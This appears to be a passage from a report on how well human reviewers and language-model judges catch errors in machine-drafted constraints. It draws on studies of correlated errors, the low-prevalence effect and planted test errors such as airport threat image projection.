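For these programmers the multiplier is 0.739 / 0.51, or about 1.45, so odds of 9 to 1 become 13 to 1. A reviewer who accepts drafts at random has a multiplier of 1. Accepting every correct draft would raise the programmers' multiplier only to 1.96, while accepting half as many incorrect drafts would double it to 2.9.

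Other reviewers whose acceptance and detection rates are available compare as follows:

| Reviewers | a | d | Multiplier | 90% correct becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers judging assertions | 74% | 49% | 1.4 | 93% |
| Students judging Daikon's invariants, worst group | 75% | 41% | 1.3 | 92% |
| Students judging Daikon's invariants, best group | 76% | 74% | 2.9 | 96% |
| Experts judging an AI's scores for teaching videos | 90% | 44% | 1.6 | 94% |
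| GPT-4o judging students' axioms | 86% | 38% | 1.4 | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3 judging students' axioms | 63% | 88% | 5.4 | 98% |

The two models were equally accurate overall, but an acceptance from DeepSeek was much better evidence that an axiom was right. DeepSeek's figure is rough because it missed only three flawed axioms. None of the human groups reached a multiplier of 3.

### Adding a second reviewer

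Suppose that several reviewers with the programmers' rates judge each draft separately. If their mistakes are independent, the result depends on how the team combines their votes:

| Rule for accepting a draft | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 74% | 51% | 1.45 |
| Both of two accept | 55% | 26% | 2.10 |
| At least one of two accepts | 93% | 76% | 1.23 |
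| At least two of three accept | 83% | 51.5% | 1.61 |

If 90% of drafts are correct, requiring two reviewers to accept each one would raise that share to 95% but reject nearly half of the correct drafts. A majority vote of three reviewers would keep more correct drafts than a single reviewer does, but also slightly more wrong ones, because each reviewer misses just over half of the errors.

Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. For five functions in the assertion experiment, the shares of programmers who caught the incorrect assertion were 10%, 18%, 60%, 75% and 82%, an average of 49%. Two programmers picked at random would both accept the wrong assertion in about 35% of cases, compared with 26% if every assertion were equally hard. The researchers chose three of these functions because their results were lopsided, so 35% is probably too high for the whole set. But whenever some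 errors are harder to see than others, a second reviewer adds less than independence would predict.

Knight and Leveson found the same problem among programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities separately write a program from one specification, then ran a million tests on each program in 1984. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than independent mistakes would explain, and in some tests eight failed together. They had suspected that people working alone make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. A rule that requires "more than 12 months" of service instead of "at least 12" has a boundary mistake that two reviewers could easily both miss.

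A second review helps more when the first reviewer missed an error through inattention than when they misunderstood the constraint. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) showed people each display of letters twice and asked them to find a T among Ls (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*). They estimated that 20% to 30% of the misses were tied to the display and the rest were random. A reviewer who skims past the word "only" in an axiom may well notice it next time, but one who thinks that "only" implies "at least one" will accept the axiom again, and so will a colleague with the same misunderstanding.

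Using language models as extra reviewers does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli measured how strongly the models' mistakes were correlated and converted the average correlation, r, into a number of independent votes:

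```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)  ≈  2.2
```

Here k is the number of models. An unlimited number of models with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors may be defensible, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences.

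Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they are accurate or come from the same developer. A team that uses a model to check drafts should therefore at least avoid the model that wrote them. Pairing a human reviewer with software that searches for counterexamples is more promising, because the software is unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

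### Constraints that nobody drafted

The calculation so far covers only constraints that appear among the drafts. The share of all needed constraints that end up in use is c × a, where c is the coverage. With 60% coverage and reviewers like the programmers, that share is 0.60 × 0.739, or about 44%. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 60%.

Coverage is hard to improve partly because axioms are often implicit, as Bakker and colleagues note, so a model may find no trace of them in the source. The prompt also matters, since models in their benchmark scored higher when each prompt asked for one type of axiom than when one prompt asked for all five.

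Experts can fill some of the gaps by listing constraints before they see the drafts. Suppose an expert lists 30% of the needed constraints and keeps all of them, and the model's 60% is independent of that list. The share that survives rises from 44% to 61%:

```
0.30 + 0.70 × 0.44  ≈  0.61
```

If the model had already drafted everything on the expert's list, the share would be only 52%. The list would still prevent those constraints from being wrongly rejected, but it would add no new ones. Both figures hold only if somebody formalises the listed constraints correctly.

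Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many constraints are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the model has drafted 60 correct constraints, the expert has listed 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model found 24 of the expert's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the needed constraints, there are 60 / 0.8 = 75 in total. The two lists together contain 66, so about nine are missing.

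This estimate is probably too low because the expert and the model will both think of the obvious constraints, and that overlap makes the model's coverage look better than it is. If neither thought of patients waiting in accident and emergency, comparing their lists would not reveal the gap. It can also be hard to decide whether two differently worded constraints are the same. The method is most useful as a warning, since a small overlap means that many constraints are probably missing.

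### When wrong drafts become rare

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Half of the assertions in the programmers' experiment were wrong, while a good model might get one draft in 50 wrong.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Mitroff and Biggs later studied players of a phone game who searched simulated luggage for banned items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science.

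*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

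A shift of this kind would change both rates in the formula. Suppose the programmers became more willing to accept drafts, so that they caught only 25% of the errors. If their ability to tell right from wrong stayed the same, a standard model of such decisions implies that they would now accept about 90% of the correct drafts. For 1,000 drafts with ten errors:

| | Errors caught | Correct drafts rejected | Multiplier |
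|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 4.9 | 258 | 1.45 |
| After the shift | 2.5 | 98 | 1.20 |

The reviewers catch half as many errors but reject 160 fewer correct drafts. This could be a sensible trade-off for minor errors, but probably not for errors that endanger patients.

It is unclear whether reviewers of constraints would shift in this way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, but reviewers rarely find out so quickly. In some studies of classification, which is more like review than searching a picture is, people without feedback shifted in the opposite direction and began to count borderline cases when real examples became rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a wrong axiom might likewise start objecting to harmless wording. In another study, novices and experts who looked for cancerous blood cells without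 feedback did not shift significantly in either direction.

The causes of misses may differ too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention. The attention of constraint reviewers could wander too, but they can also read a wrong axiom attentively and still not see what it allows, whereas a person who finds a T among Ls knows at once that it is a T. The visual research is therefore a good reason to measure detection at the error rate reviewers will face, but its numbers do not apply to constraint review.

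### Planted threats in luggage

Airports have long experience with planted errors. Many use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

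A team could use the same method to estimate how many errors its reviewers missed. Suppose it mixes 40 planted errors into a batch, and the reviewers catch 30 of them along with 15 of the model's own errors. If they caught the same share of the model's errors as of the planted ones, 75%, then the model made 20 errors and five remain. With only 40 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which would leave between two and ten errors.

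The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's projected images, and the ratings implied that 34% of such images looked wrong. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Most of the problems involved loose items in trays (65% of images), and few involved bags (8%). Screeners caught 88% of projected threats, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. Although the two figures come from different tests, the gap is a good reason not to assume that planted and real threats are equally hard to find.

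For constraints, the most realistic planted errors would be mistakes that the drafting model really made and somebody later corrected.

Planting errors can also change how well people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for two kinds of rare letter. Planting extra letters raised the share of real ones they found from 68.7% to 74.4% without increasing false alarms. This helps if the planting continues, but if a team stops after a week, its reviewers may do worse afterwards than they did during the test.

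When the researchers planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew students' gaze to similar shapes. Reading axioms is different from searching for letters, but a team that plants only swaps of "some" and "only" has little reason to expect its reviewers to get better at noticing missing deadlines.

Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared having two people examine every image with having one person do so and spend the time saved on extra images with planted targets. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With realistic images, the planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more false ones, without convincingly improving their ability to tell the two apart. The experiments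 were small and the participants were not radiologists, but the results favour using a modest number of planted errors to measure review over using a large number to improve it.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "known" means that the researchers knew which items were wrong but had not planted them in a working process.

| Who reviewed | What they saw | Errors planted? | Detection rate | What else checked the result |
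|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts in a chemistry and biology file format (IDEA2) | competency questions | no | unknown | the other experts' votes |
| 19 ontology engineers (OE-Assist) | a model's verdict and query, with the ontology | known | 44% | nothing |
| Cell Ontology curators | an agent's edits, with a summary of their effects | no | unknown | a reasoner and other automatic checks |
| 30 students | Daikon's invariants, on paper | known | 41–74%, by group | nothing |
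| 86 programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment | assertions, often with explanations | known | 49% | nothing |
| 62 people, mostly volunteers from the public | rules for capture the flag | known | under 40% for rules that allowed a loss | nothing |
| 50 crowd workers (PICK) | histories of coloured lights | known | not measured; 56% of answers were right | software that chose the histories |
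| People correcting Ryanair's refund rules | extracted rules and test results | no | unknown | a solver |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's conjectures | statements in Lean | no | unknown | automated provers |
| 27 radiologists | mammograms with a suggested category | yes | 20–46%, by experience | nothing |
| 12 people with teaching experience | an AI's scores for videos | yes | 44% | their own earlier scores |
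| Airport screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study | X-ray images of luggage | yes | 88% | not reported |

These detection rates measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The programmers only had to reject a wrong assertion. The radiologists had to give the right category, so rejecting a wrong suggestion but choosing another wrong category still counted as a failure. The capture-the-flag players chose among three answers, while the video experts could express partial agreement.

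The errors also differed in number and kind. About half of the programmers' assertions were wrong, compared with 30% of the suggestions in OE-Assist and far fewer of the airport images. The programmers' 49% applies only to assertions that are too strict, and the video experts' 44% applies only to errors they could check against the video.

Several of the studies also do not report what share of the correct items the reviewers accepted. The reviewers differed in knowledge, time and tools, so the table cannot show which of these made the difference. Experiments that changed one thing at a time, such as giving counterexamples to only some programmers, are better evidence of that.
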